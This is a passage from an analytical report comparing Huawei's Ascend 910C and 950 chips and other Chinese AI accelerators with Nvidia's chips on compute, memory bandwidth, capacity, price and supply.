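Five times the 910C's TPP is about 60,000, which is the TPP of a chip that does 15 PFLOPS in FP4 (15,000 TFLOPS × 4 bits). The B300 in Nvidia's racks runs at that speed. The slower server version of the B300 has 4.5 times the 910C's TPP, and a B200 has 3.3 times. The fivefold claim therefore almost certainly compares a B300 in FP4 with a 910C in FP16.

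TPP counts an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 operation, which is reasonable for measuring how much arithmetic hardware a chip contains. But if a customer's model works equally well in either format, both operations are equally useful, and the server B300 is 18 times as fast as the 910C. For a model that needs FP16 throughout, the best comparison in the first table is the B200, which is 3.3 times as fast as the 910C. McGuire acknowledges that TPP leaves out the benefit of short formats and expects including it to widen the American lead, which is correct for the 910C.

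His ratio is also out of date. The B300's lead in TPP rises to about 6 times for the server version and 7 times for the rack version if it is compared with Huawei's newer 950DT instead of the 910C, because the 950DT has a lower TPP.

### Why the newer Ascend scores lower

Xu's rounded speeds give the 950 a TPP of 8,000 in both FP8 and FP4. The white paper's figures for the top grade give 8,752 because they include the vector cores, which handle work other than matrix multiplication. The vector cores seem to add about 61 TFLOPS in every format, which raises TPP most in FP16, where each operation has the most bits. Both totals are well below the 910C's 12,000 to 12,500.

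McGuire saw this as a regression and wrote that it could mean Chinese factories are struggling to make high-performing AI chips in quantity. He also suggested that TSMC in Taiwan may have illicitly made the vast majority of the 910B and 910C chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, few or none. Epoch AI attributes the drop to Huawei's choice of smaller dies, which are more likely to be free of defects. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC.

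The chips' dimensions support Epoch AI's account of the mechanism. Huawei cut the logic area by 40% from the 910C to the 950, but TPP fell by only 27%, so TPP per square millimetre rose from about 9.0 to 10.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. Some of the gain may come from the 950's two separate dies for external connections, which free room on the main ones. If SMIC's transistors were holding the 950 back, this density should have fallen.

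Still, Epoch AI's explanation depends on much of McGuire's, because a company that could order large dies from TSMC would have had less reason to shrink them. The 910B is also a precedent. CSET found that Huawei gave it fewer active cores than the first 910, and thought the likely cause was poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. It also found that only 75% of the advertised performance gain came from better hardware. The lower TPP doesn't support the stronger claim that Huawei's designs got worse, because Huawei used some of the remaining silicon for things that TPP doesn't count.

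The first of these is native support for FP8 and FP4. The 910C runs FP8 jobs in FP16 at 752 TFLOPS, while the top 950DT runs them at 1,034, or 37% faster. The 950DT is 2.7 times as fast in FP4 but 27% slower in FP16. The FP8 gain is smaller for lower grades of the 950. The Atlas 350 reaches 804 TFLOPS, 7% more than the 910C. Xu also claimed that HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, is close to FP16 in precision and runs at about the speed of FP8. Developers who trust Huawei's claim can move work out of FP16, where the 950 is weakest.

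The other gain is in programming. Earlier Ascend chips used only SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a block of numbers at once. SIMD uses silicon efficiently, but the programmer has to arrange the data into regular blocks first. Nvidia built CUDA around SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which many threads run the same instruction and each can fetch its own data from a different place. The 950 supports both. Huawei also reduced the minimum amount of data the chip can fetch from memory at a time, from 512 bytes to 128, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs scattered values.

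SIMT support makes it easier to bring a CUDA program's way of organising work to an Ascend chip, though it doesn't make the program itself run there. Epoch AI notes that Huawei used die area for the feature while shrinking the die.

### The gap in years

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by four years, because Huawei's 2026 950DT has half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100.

If anything, four years understates the 950DT's lag, because the chip has only half the H100's speed. By TPP, it falls between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022. Assuming steady percentage growth between those two, Nvidia would have passed the 950DT's level around the middle of 2021, more than five years before the 950DT's planned release. By the same method, the 910C was about three years behind when it came out in early 2025. If we compare FP8 speed instead, using FP16 for chips that lack FP8,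 the 950DT trails by about five years and the 910C by three and a half.

The five-year lag is consistent with Rubin's TPP being 16 times the 950DT's. Nvidia's TPP rose 8.8-fold in the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin, and at that pace it would rise about 15-fold in five years. If the lag stays at five years, Huawei is improving as fast as Nvidia in percentage terms, while the absolute difference in speed keeps growing.

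A lag in years is also an imperfect measure, partly because it depends on which dates one counts from. Both companies announce chips long before customers have them in quantity. It also counts each year of Nvidia's progress as equally hard to repeat, but a Chinese company without access to TSMC's newer processes can't simply follow the same path a few years later. And it leaves out memory bandwidth, where the 950DT is ahead of the H100.

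## How far apart are the chips in memory bandwidth and capacity?

Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory than in arithmetic speed. The Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's FP4 speed but half its memory bandwidth. It has about half the H100's FP8 speed but more memory bandwidth and capacity.

The table covers the same chips as the peak compute comparison. The A100 and H100 both have 80 GB of memory, so one column compares each chip's capacity with both.

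| Chip | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth | Capacity, × A100 or H100 | Bandwidth, × A100 | Bandwidth, × H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2e | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| H200 | HBM3e | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | HBM3e | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| B300 | HBM3e | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
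| Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Ascend 910B | HBM2e | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s (inferred) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2e | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores | HiBL 1.0 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
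| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | HiZQ 2.0 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

HBM2e, HBM3, HBM3e and HBM4 are successive generations of high-bandwidth memory. HiBL and HiZQ are Huawei's names for its own memory. The figures for Rubin and the 950DT so far come from their makers' announcements.

The 910C's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports similar ratios to those in the table. It says Huawei's system of 384 910Cs has over 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's rack of 72 B200s, and the table's figures give 3.7 and 2.1. For the 910B, Epoch AI assumes 64 GB, and the bandwidth in the table is half the 910C's because the 910C appears to join two 910B dies.

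### Conflicting figures

Huawei originally announced the 950PR with 128 GB at up to 1.6 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* (2025). But TrendForce lists the Atlas 350, the first product to use the chip, with 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s. Both sets of figures are right, because the Atlas 350 uses the 28-core grade of the 950PR. According to Lockwood, that grade has an eighth less memory, bandwidth and on-chip cache than the 32-core one.

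The two versions of the 950DT differ only in capacity. Xu announced 144 GB, but Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* and *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* both list 96 GB per chip, still at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the height of the chip's four memory stacks. At 3 GB per die, twelve-die stacks give the chip 144 GB and eight-die stacks give it 96 GB. A faulty stack is an unlikely explanation, because losing one of the four would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth to 3 TB/s. The shorter stacks also suit CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which is more likely to be mass-producing eight-die stacks than twelve-die ones.

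Xu said the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would have 1,152 TB of memory, which requires 144 GB per chip. With the 96 GB chips that Huawei now lists, it would have 768 TB, a third less.

Published figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth include both 22 TB/s and 19.2 TB/s. The table and Epoch AI both use 22 TB/s, which Nvidia announced in January 2026. Rubin has eight memory stacks with 2,048 data lines each, so 22 TB/s requires about 10.7 billion bits a second per line, while 19.2 TB/s requires about 9.4 billion. The lower figure may therefore describe a slower grade of memory, but that is a guess from the arithmetic. Using 19.2 TB/s would reduce Rubin's bandwidth lead over the 950DT from 5.5 times to 4.8 times.

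### Why the memory gap is smaller

This table shows each Nvidia chip's lead over the 950DT. The compute column compares FP8 performance for the H100 and H200 and FP4 for the rest, using the 950DT's best grade in each format.

| Nvidia chip | Compute | Bandwidth | Capacity, against 144 GB | Capacity, against 96 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| H200 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
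| B200 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| B300 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rubin | 17 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT because it has eight memory stacks rather than four. Each stack supplies about 1 TB/s in both chips, so on paper Huawei has matched, per stack, the generation of memory that Nvidia uses in Blackwell. It has not done the same in arithmetic, where the 950DT has less logic silicon than the B300 and gets less work out of each square millimetre. A memory stack's speed depends mostly on the company that makes the memory.

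Rubin weakens this pattern. Its eight HBM4 stacks each supply about 2.75 TB/s, so from the B300 to Rubin, Nvidia's bandwidth lead over the 950DT grows slightly faster than its compute lead.

The lag in years also looks shorter when measured by bandwidth. Nvidia's best chip had 3.35 TB/s in 2022 (the H100) and 4.8 TB/s in 2024 (the H200), so at a steady rate of growth it would have passed the 950DT's 4 TB/s in 2023. That is about three years before the 950DT's planned release, compared with more than five years by total processing performance. McGuire noted in December 2025 that Huawei planned no chip with more bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960, its next generation.

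### Operations per byte

A chip's peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth, in operations per byte, shows how it balances arithmetic and memory. This ratio roughly doubles each time the number format halves in length, because a byte holds more numbers, so it's a poor way to compare chips that use different formats.

The last column of the next table corrects for this by giving the number of tokens that must share one pass over a model's weights before arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights. Each weight needs two operations per token, or one operation per byte in FP16, two in FP8 and four in FP4. The number of tokens is the number of users in a batch during decode, when the model writes its answers, and the length of the prompt during prefill, when it reads the prompt.

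| Chip | Format | Operations per byte | Tokens per pass before arithmetic is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP16 | 153 | 153 |
| H100 | FP8 | 591 | 295 |
| H200 | FP8 | 412 | 206 |
| B200 | FP4 | 1,250 | 313 |
| B300 | FP4 | 1,688 | 422 |
| Rubin | FP4 | 1,591 | 398 |
| Ascend 910C | FP16 | 235 | 235 |
| Ascend 950PR | FP4 | 1,115 | 279 |
| Ascend 950DT | FP4 | 502 | 125 |

The 950DT has the most memory bandwidth relative to its compute of any chip here, including the A100. It suits decode with small or medium batches, where the operator wants fast responses for each user. The B300 and Rubin need large batches or long prompts to reach their full speed. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100, which improves decode but does little for prefill.

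For a given model in FP4, the B300's advantage over the 950DT therefore depends on the batch size. Up to 125 users, the B300 is 2.0 times as fast, because memory bandwidth limits both chips. Between 125 and 422 users, its lead grows in proportion to the batch, reaching about 4 times at 250 users. Above 422 users, it stays at 6.7 times. In prefill, the B300 has the full 6.7-fold lead for any prompt longer than 422 tokens, or about a page of text.

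The 950PR has almost the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic performance as the H100, which is surprising because Huawei sells the 950PR as a prefill specialist, while Nvidia sells the H100 for every kind of AI work. The 950PR has roughly half the H100's arithmetic performance and bandwidth, with 60% more memory capacity. Its lower bandwidth makes it weak at decode.

### Why Huawei made two versions

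Xu presented the split as a response to different workloads. Prefill needs more arithmetic as prompts get longer, and recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, also need more and more. Neither needs much memory bandwidth. Xu added that they don't necessarily need a lot of memory on the chip either, because a system can keep some of the data in other layers of memory. The 950PR's cheaper memory would lower the cost of the hardware for this work. The 950DT is for decode and training, which need fast memory and fast links between chips.

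The balance figures support the technical part of this argument. In FP8, arithmetic speed limits the 950PR once a prompt reaches about 290 tokens, so faster memory would sit mostly idle on longer prompts.

Epoch AI says Huawei left HBM off the 950PR partly because it could not get enough, a reason Xu didn't give. At the start of 2026, CXMT made too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. The release order fits this explanation, since Huawei scheduled the 950DT three quarters after the 950PR, which gave CXMT time to expand. The quantities also make it plausible. Epoch AI estimates 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026, which at 128 GB each would use about 96 million GB of memory, and 320,000 units of the 950DT, which at 96 GB each would use about 31 million GB. Putting HBM on both chips would have required about four times as much as putting it on the 950DT alone.

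Both explanations can be true, since a company that is short of HBM has reason to save it for the jobs that need it. Using one chip to read the prompt and another to write the answer has drawbacks for the operator, though. The first chip must send the second its KV cache for the prompt. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a 4,000-token prompt, that is roughly 0.7 GB, which takes about 13 milliseconds over the 400-gigabit network connection that Huawei lists for each chip in its Atlas 650E server. That delay is small, but the operator also has to buy the two chips in the right proportion, which changes with the length of users' prompts and answers.

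### Is the 950PR's memory really HBM?

Huawei's Xu called HiBL 1.0, the memory in the Atlas 350, a "low-cost HBM", and the Atlas 350's specifications list its 112 GB as HBM. But Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, which is cheaper and slower than HBM.

Epoch AI's case that the 950PR uses LPDDR rather than HBM rests partly on supply. When the chip went into production, CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities but very little HBM. Epoch AI also cites a purported photograph of the chip, in which the large modules that look like memory are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which needs very short wires. This is the strongest evidence if the photograph is genuine and the modules are memory, but Epoch AI is cautious about both.

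The 950PR's specifications leave it unclear what type of memory it uses. It has the same capacity as the 910C and half the bandwidth, as one would expect from cheaper memory, but its 1.6 TB/s is also roughly what four of the A100's HBM2e stacks would supply. Huawei would need about 1,500 data lines to reach that speed with LPDDR running at 8.5 billion bits a second per line. That is a lot for LPDDR, but less than a third of the 5,120 lines in the first A100's memory connection.

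Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei somewhere between the two types, which would make Huawei's label partly a matter of definition. Huawei had not disclosed how it made or packaged its memory when it announced the chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and the supplier was still unknown when the Atlas 350 went on sale (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026)). Epoch AI's conclusion is likely but unproven, and it cites no teardown of the 950PR. The label doesn't matter to customers, who need to know the bandwidth, but the type of memory affects estimates of how many chips Huawei can make, because any HBM used in the 950PR would reduce the supply for the 950DT.

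### What capacity decides

A chip's memory must hold the model's weights before it can hold anything else. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB in FP8. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, so it can't hold them. Huawei's Atlas 650E, with eight 96 GB 950DTs, has 768 GB, which leaves 97 GB free. Eight of the 144 GB 950DTs would leave 481 GB, and eight of Nvidia's B300s would leave about 1,630 GB.

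DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs as much memory as other very large models but much less arithmetic. A chip such as the 950DT, which has a lot of memory for its computing speed, suits models like this.

The memory left over after loading the model limits how many users a chip can serve at once and how long their conversations can be. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token of conversation. At one byte per number, a 4,000-token conversation takes about 0.66 GB of cache. The chip must read that cache again for each new token, so filling the memory with users slows each of them down. The table shows the best case for a single chip that holds the model in FP8 and fills the rest of its memory with such conversations.

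| Chip | Free after weights | Conversations | Tokens a second, each user | Tokens a second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 GB | 15 | 42 | 630 |
| H200 | 71 GB | 108 | 34 | 3,700 |
| B300 | 218 GB | 332 | 28 | 9,200 |
| Ascend 950PR, 128 GB | 58 GB | 88 | 13 | 1,100 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 26 GB | 39 | 42 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT, 144 GB | 74 GB | 112 | 28 | 3,100 |

Memory bandwidth limits speed in every row. On each pass, the H100 spends about 24 milliseconds reading memory and needs only about 1 millisecond for the arithmetic. The B300 leads the larger 950DT about threefold, though it has only twice the bandwidth, because it has almost three times as much free memory for users.

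The larger 950DT produces almost twice as many tokens as the smaller one, although both have the same bandwidth and arithmetic speed. The smaller version has a third less memory but about two thirds less space for conversations, because the model's weights take up 70 GB on both.

The H100 does poorly mostly because the comparison uses a single chip. Two H100s sharing the model would have 90 GB free and twice the bandwidth, enough for 137 conversations and about 5,700 tokens a second, nine times the rate of one H100. Per chip, that is close to the larger 950DT's rate. These figures are upper limits that leave out communication between the chips and the working memory that programs need, so real systems will fall short of them.

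### Bandwidth per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the B300 and the 950DT both offer 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar, assuming the same prices as in its compute comparison, $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, the 144 GB version of the 950DT also matches the B300 in capacity per dollar, at 7.2 GB per $1,000, while the 96 GB version offers a third less.

The 950DT and B300 tie in bandwidth per dollar only if the 950DT costs exactly half as much. If it cost $25,000, Nvidia would lead by 25%, and if it cost $15,000, Huawei would lead by a third.

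The price of the Atlas 350, which uses the 950PR, suggests that $20,000 may be too low for the 950DT. Tom's Hardware put the card at 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, which gives about 0.09 GB/s of bandwidth and 0.10 TFLOPS of FP4 compute per dollar. At $20,000, the 950DT would give just as much compute per dollar and more than twice the bandwidth, so there would be little reason to buy the 950PR even for prefill. Huawei presumably chose cheaper memory for the 950PR to make it the better deal for prefill, so it will probably charge more than $20,000 for the 950DT, unless the Atlas 350's price includes a large premium over the chip's.

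## How do Chinese chips other than Huawei's compare?

Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese-designed accelerators that customers in China received in 2025. The research firm IDC counted about 1.65 million, including 812,000 from Huawei, according to 聯合新聞網's *對標輝達H20！百度崑崙芯首度展示全國產AI晶片M100* (2026). T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, shipped 265,000. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, and Cambricon, an independent designer in Beijing, each shipped about 116,000. Smaller designers such as Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren shipped the remaining 340,000 or so.

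Other Chinese chip designers publish far less about their chips than Huawei or Nvidia does. The table covers chips with at least one compute or memory figure from the designer or an outside analyst. The multiples compare TPP. None of the figures comes from an independent test.

| Chip | Designer | Date | Peak compute, dense | Memory | Memory bandwidth | × A100 | × H100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
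| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | previewed 2022 | about 250 TFLOPS, FP16 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.25 | think-tank estimate |
| Siyuan 690 | Cambricon | 2026 | over 700 TFLOPS, FP16 | – | – | 2.2 | 0.71 | brokerage estimate |
| Kunlun P800 | Baidu | 2024 | 345 TFLOPS, FP16 | 96 GB | – | 1.1 | 0.35 | press report |
| MTT S5000 | Moore Threads | 2025 | 1,000 TFLOPS, FP8 | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1.6 | 0.51 | company claim |
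| BR100 | Biren | 2022, never sold in volume | 1,024 TFLOPS, FP16 | 64 GB | 1.64 TB/s | 3.3 | 1.04 | company claim |
| Zhenwu 810E | Alibaba | listed January 2026 | – | 96 GB | – | – | – | company claim |
| Zhenwu M890 | Alibaba | May 2026 | – | 144 GB | – | – | – | company claim |
| Zhenwu V900 | Alibaba | due early 2027 | – | 216 GB | – | – | – | company claim |

### The chips with a compute figure

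McGuire rated the Siyuan 590 at 80% of an A100 in December 2025 and called it Cambricon's best chip. If he meant TPP, the 590 scores about 4,000, under the US export limit of 4,800. Cambricon had previewed the 590 in September 2022, so the design was more than three years old when he made the comparison, and the A100 was five.

The 590's successor, the Siyuan 690, went into mass production in 2026. According to 中财网's *寒武纪半年收入利润双翻倍 CSP训练突破打开增长空间* (2026), brokerage analysts put its FP16 speed at more than 700 TFLOPS. That would be nearly three times the 590's speed and close to the 752 TFLOPS of Huawei's Ascend 910C. If the analysts are right, McGuire's 80% figure no longer applies to Cambricon's best chip, though it probably still applies to most Cambricon chips in use.

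Moore Threads' MTT S5000 is roughly half as fast as an H100 for both prefill and decode, though the main uncertainty is the number format of its claimed compute. The company claims up to 1,000 TFLOPS of dense "AI compute", which 蔡 (2026), in *摩爾線程營收大增243%*, reported without a format. In FP16 that would match the H100, but OhmyNews' *엔비디아 없이 돌아가는 중국 GPU 생태계, 한국엔 기회인가 위기인가* gives the figure as FP8, which makes the S5000 half as fast. (The article puts the chip at about a quarter of an H100 because it divides by 3,958 TFLOPS, the H100's sparse rate.) The S5000 also has about half the H100's memory bandwidth and the same 80 GB capacity.

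Moore Threads announced a successor, Huashan, in December 2025 and placed it between Hopper, the H100's generation, and Blackwell in compute, memory bandwidth and link speed, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *ムーアスレッドが次世代チップ発表､加速する中国の国産AI半導体開発*. The company's chief executive, Zhang Jianzhong, said the new architecture does 50% more arithmetic per unit of area on the same manufacturing process. With that gain, a chip the size of the S5000 would reach about 1,500 TFLOPS in FP8, so Huashan would need about a third more silicon, or a better process, to match the H100.

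### The chips without one

Alibaba has sold more accelerators than any Chinese company except Huawei, but it hasn't given a peak compute figure for any of the three chips in the table. T-Head's website lists the Zhenwu 810E with 96 GB of HBM2e and chip-to-chip links of 700 GB/s. Industry sources told Chinese media that the chip outperforms Nvidia's A800 and comes close to the H20 (蔡, 2026, *阿里自研AI晶片「真武」亮相*). These claims can't both describe peak compute, because the A800 does 312 TFLOPS in FP16 and the H20 only 148. They make more sense as claims about running models, where the H20's 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth gives it an advantage over the A800.

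Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* lists the 810E's memory bandwidth as 700 GB/s, less than a quarter of the H20's. That figure is almost certainly the chip-to-chip link speed, mislabeled as memory bandwidth. The A100 gets 2.04 TB/s from five 16 GB stacks of HBM2e, so six such stacks, which would match the 810E's 96 GB, could supply about 2.4 TB/s.

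Alibaba compares each new Zhenwu chip with the one before it, and says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E and the V900 three times that of the M890. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026) reported that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China when the company unveiled it in September 2026. Mass production is due to start in the first quarter of 2027.

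If both threefold gains applied to peak compute, and the 810E falls between the H20 and the A800, the V900 would do 1,300 to 2,800 TFLOPS in FP16, or 1.3 to 2.8 times the H100. The bottom of that range would beat Huawei's Ascend 960DT, which is due in the same quarter with 2 PFLOPS in FP8, so Wu's claim isn't absurd. But the assumption about peak compute is weak, because Alibaba's figure for the M890 comes from training jobs such as autonomous driving, as 钟 (2026) reported in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型*. Gains on a job can come from memory, links or software as well as arithmetic. The V900 trails the 960DT on memory capacity and link speed, the two specifications that Alibaba has published, as TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032* pointed out.

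Baidu displayed its Kunlun M100 in July 2026 without official specifications. The chip is designed for inference and made entirely in China, and press reports describe it as a rival to the H20 with slightly less memory. Baidu's training chip, the M300, is due in early 2027. MetaX has begun selling its C600, also from an all-Chinese supply chain, according to 聯合新聞網's *GPU廠沐曦拚A+H股上市*, which gives no figures for speed or memory. Tom's Hardware lists Hygon among the companies with sizeable shipments in 2025 but gives no shipment figures or specifications.

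The most direct comparison with a recent Nvidia chip comes from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer. In October 2026 it demonstrated its Tiangai 300 to journalists and claimed 1.05 times the throughput of an H200 per card, according to City News Service's *Iluvatar CoreX's New GPU Matches Nvidia H200 in Inference Tests*. The test ran from prompt to answer, with separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. 聯合新聞網's *陸產GPU性能 直逼輝達 H200* attributes the result to an unnamed third party. The company said it was comparing real output for a particular model and set-up. That is a fairer measure than peak compute but easier to skew, since the result depends on which model the company picked and how well the H200's software was tuned. Without a published method, the result shows only that the Tiangai 300 can match an H200 on at least one job, assuming the tester ran the H200 properly.

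### The BR100

In August 2022, Biren, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2019, announced the BR100, which surpassed Nvidia's H100 on one measure, with 1,024 TFLOPS in FP16 against 989. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, call it "allegedly the fastest chip on the market at the time of release" and say that China briefly held the lead.

The BR100 was only 3.5% faster than the H100, and only in FP16. Biren later built a chip on the same architecture, and that chip has no native FP8. If the BR100 also lacked native FP8, the H100 was 1.9 times as fast on any job that can use FP8.

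Memory was a bigger weakness. The BR100 had 64 GB at 1.64 TB/s, less capacity than either of Nvidia's chips and about half the H100's bandwidth. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it would have needed batches or prompts of more than 600 tokens, about twice as many as the H100. With small batches, it would have generated text at about half the H100's speed. Even in FP8, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples wouldn't have fit on one chip.

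Biren depended on TSMC to make the chip, and two US measures closed that route. The BR100's TPP of 16,384 was 3.4 times the limit that BIS set two months after the launch. According to 虎嗅网's *壁仞科技港股上市首日飙涨82%，国产GPU赛道价值重估* (2026), the BR100 fell under the controls, so Biren had to design a weaker version, the BR106. (The 2022 limit applied only to chips with links of at least 600 GB/s, and Blablová and Rahman list 412 GB/s for the BR100. They may be counting the links differently from BIS, or describing a later version.) In 2023 the US government put Biren on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed company, and Biren could no longer use TSMC even for weaker designs.

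Blablová and Rahman say that Biren never mass-produced the BR100. It moved production to factories in China, and some of its main co-founders left. Commercial sales restarted in 2024, when Biren had 0.16% of China's AI chip market by revenue, according to its prospectus, as reported by 陳 in *港股「GPU第一股」來了！壁仞科技今港股上市早盤飆逾118% 市值逾900億港元*. Biren's main product is now the BR166, which joins two dies of the 2022 architecture in one package. 虎嗅网 says that Biren has sold it only to state-backed AI projects and has no large orders from internet companies.

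Biren's replacement, the BR20X, adds FP8, FP4 and more memory, and Biren is aiming it at the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024. Biren planned to start selling it in the fourth quarter of 2026, but that now looks unlikely. On 8 October it announced that the first chips had powered on and that it expected to send samples to customers and begin mass production "within the next several quarters", according to 东方财富网's *壁仞科技新一代产品BR20X成功点亮 客户送样及商业化量产在即* (2026). Nvidia will have released Blackwell and Rubin between Biren's first flagship and its second.

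The BR100 is good evidence that a Chinese team with access to TSMC could design a chip with very high peak compute. It is weaker evidence that the chip was a competitive product, because Biren never had to show that customers could use the advertised compute.

### Who buys these chips, and for what

Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's mostly in inference. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese government had to roll back its demands that companies train models on domestic chips because the chips weren't a good enough substitute. Inference is easier for a newcomer because the operator can run many separate copies of a model on small groups of chips, whereas a large training run fails or stalls if a few of its thousands of chips do.

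Alibaba has the broadest customer base. By September 2026 it counted more than 650 outside customers for its Zhenwu chips, up from about 400 in May. It also uses the chips to train and run its own Qwen models. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI*, an opinion article from autumn 2025, says that 72% of the 23,000 accelerators at the telecoms operator China Unicom came from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Alibaba also rents out groups of 64 M890 chips, and uses such groups to serve Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion parameters) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion).

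Each group has 9,216 GB of memory, which Alibaba says is enough for a model of 10 trillion parameters. The weights alone would take 10,000 GB in FP8, so the model would fit only in a shorter format such as FP4, where they would take 5,000 GB.

Baidu, like Alibaba, is the first customer for its own chips. Kunlun chips run most of its internal language-model inference, according to 天极网's *百度智能云发布全新昆仑芯和天池超节点 最快2026年上市！* (2025). Baidu also has a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s for training, and China Merchants Bank and China Mobile have ordered the P800. Moore Threads and MetaX sell mostly to computing clusters that offer capacity to others. By the end of 2025, MetaX had sold just over 55,000 chips in total, less than a tenth of what Huawei shipped that year.

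Cambricon has no cloud business and relies on other companies' orders. 聯合新聞網's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026) cites a Caixin report that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is Cambricon's largest internet customer and has pre-ordered 200,000 chips. Tom's Hardware wrote that Cambricon expects to sell more than 500,000 units, and McGuire mentions a hope of 300,000 in 2026.

Cambricon's revenue makes both targets look too high. It took in 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, or about 56,000 yuan for each of the 116,000 cards IDC counted. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in about 9.5 billion yuan, the sum of the half-year result in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) and the third-quarter result in *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (Yicai Global, 2026). At the 2025 average price, that is about 170,000 cards, or fewer if the 690 costs more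 than the 590.

Cambricon adds even less to China's computing power. McGuire estimated that 300,000 Siyuan 590s would equal 12% of Huawei's output, measured in TPP. With IDC's shipment figures instead of his projections, the share for 2025 is about 5% if Huawei shipped only 910Cs, and 9 or 10% if it shipped only the weaker 910B.

### Competing with Huawei for wafers and memory

Chinese designers can currently sell chips with weak specifications because demand exceeds supply. 虎嗅网 puts China's demand for AI chips in 2026 at about 4.2 million and supply at 2.6 million, and expects the shortage to last until 2028 or 2029. Only two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, can make the advanced dies, and they allocate capacity by quota, giving more weight to strategic importance than to price.

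Under a quota, a designer's connections can matter as much as its design. Shanghai's government backs Biren, and Hua Hong is a shareholder, which 虎嗅网 thinks will help Biren get wafers as Hua Hong's new 7 nm production grows. Huawei has the strongest claim on SMIC's capacity because it is the largest domestic supplier. The others spend heavily to secure supply. Biren is raising about HK$4 billion, and HK01's *壁仞科技擬配售1.3億股新H股 淨籌40.2億* (2026) reports that 70% of it will go on production of the new chips, including reserving capacity and buying materials and components early. Cambricon's prepayments and inventories rose by 4.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, more than its revenue in that period.

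Chinese chip designers compete just as much for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At 96 GB each, T-Head's 265,000 chips from 2025 would have needed about 25 million GB, compared with 31 million GB for the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Some of T-Head's memory may have come from foreign suppliers or old stock. Baidu and MetaX say they have moved to all-Chinese supply chains. As other designers do the same, more of them will need HBM from CXMT, which probably supplies Huawei too.

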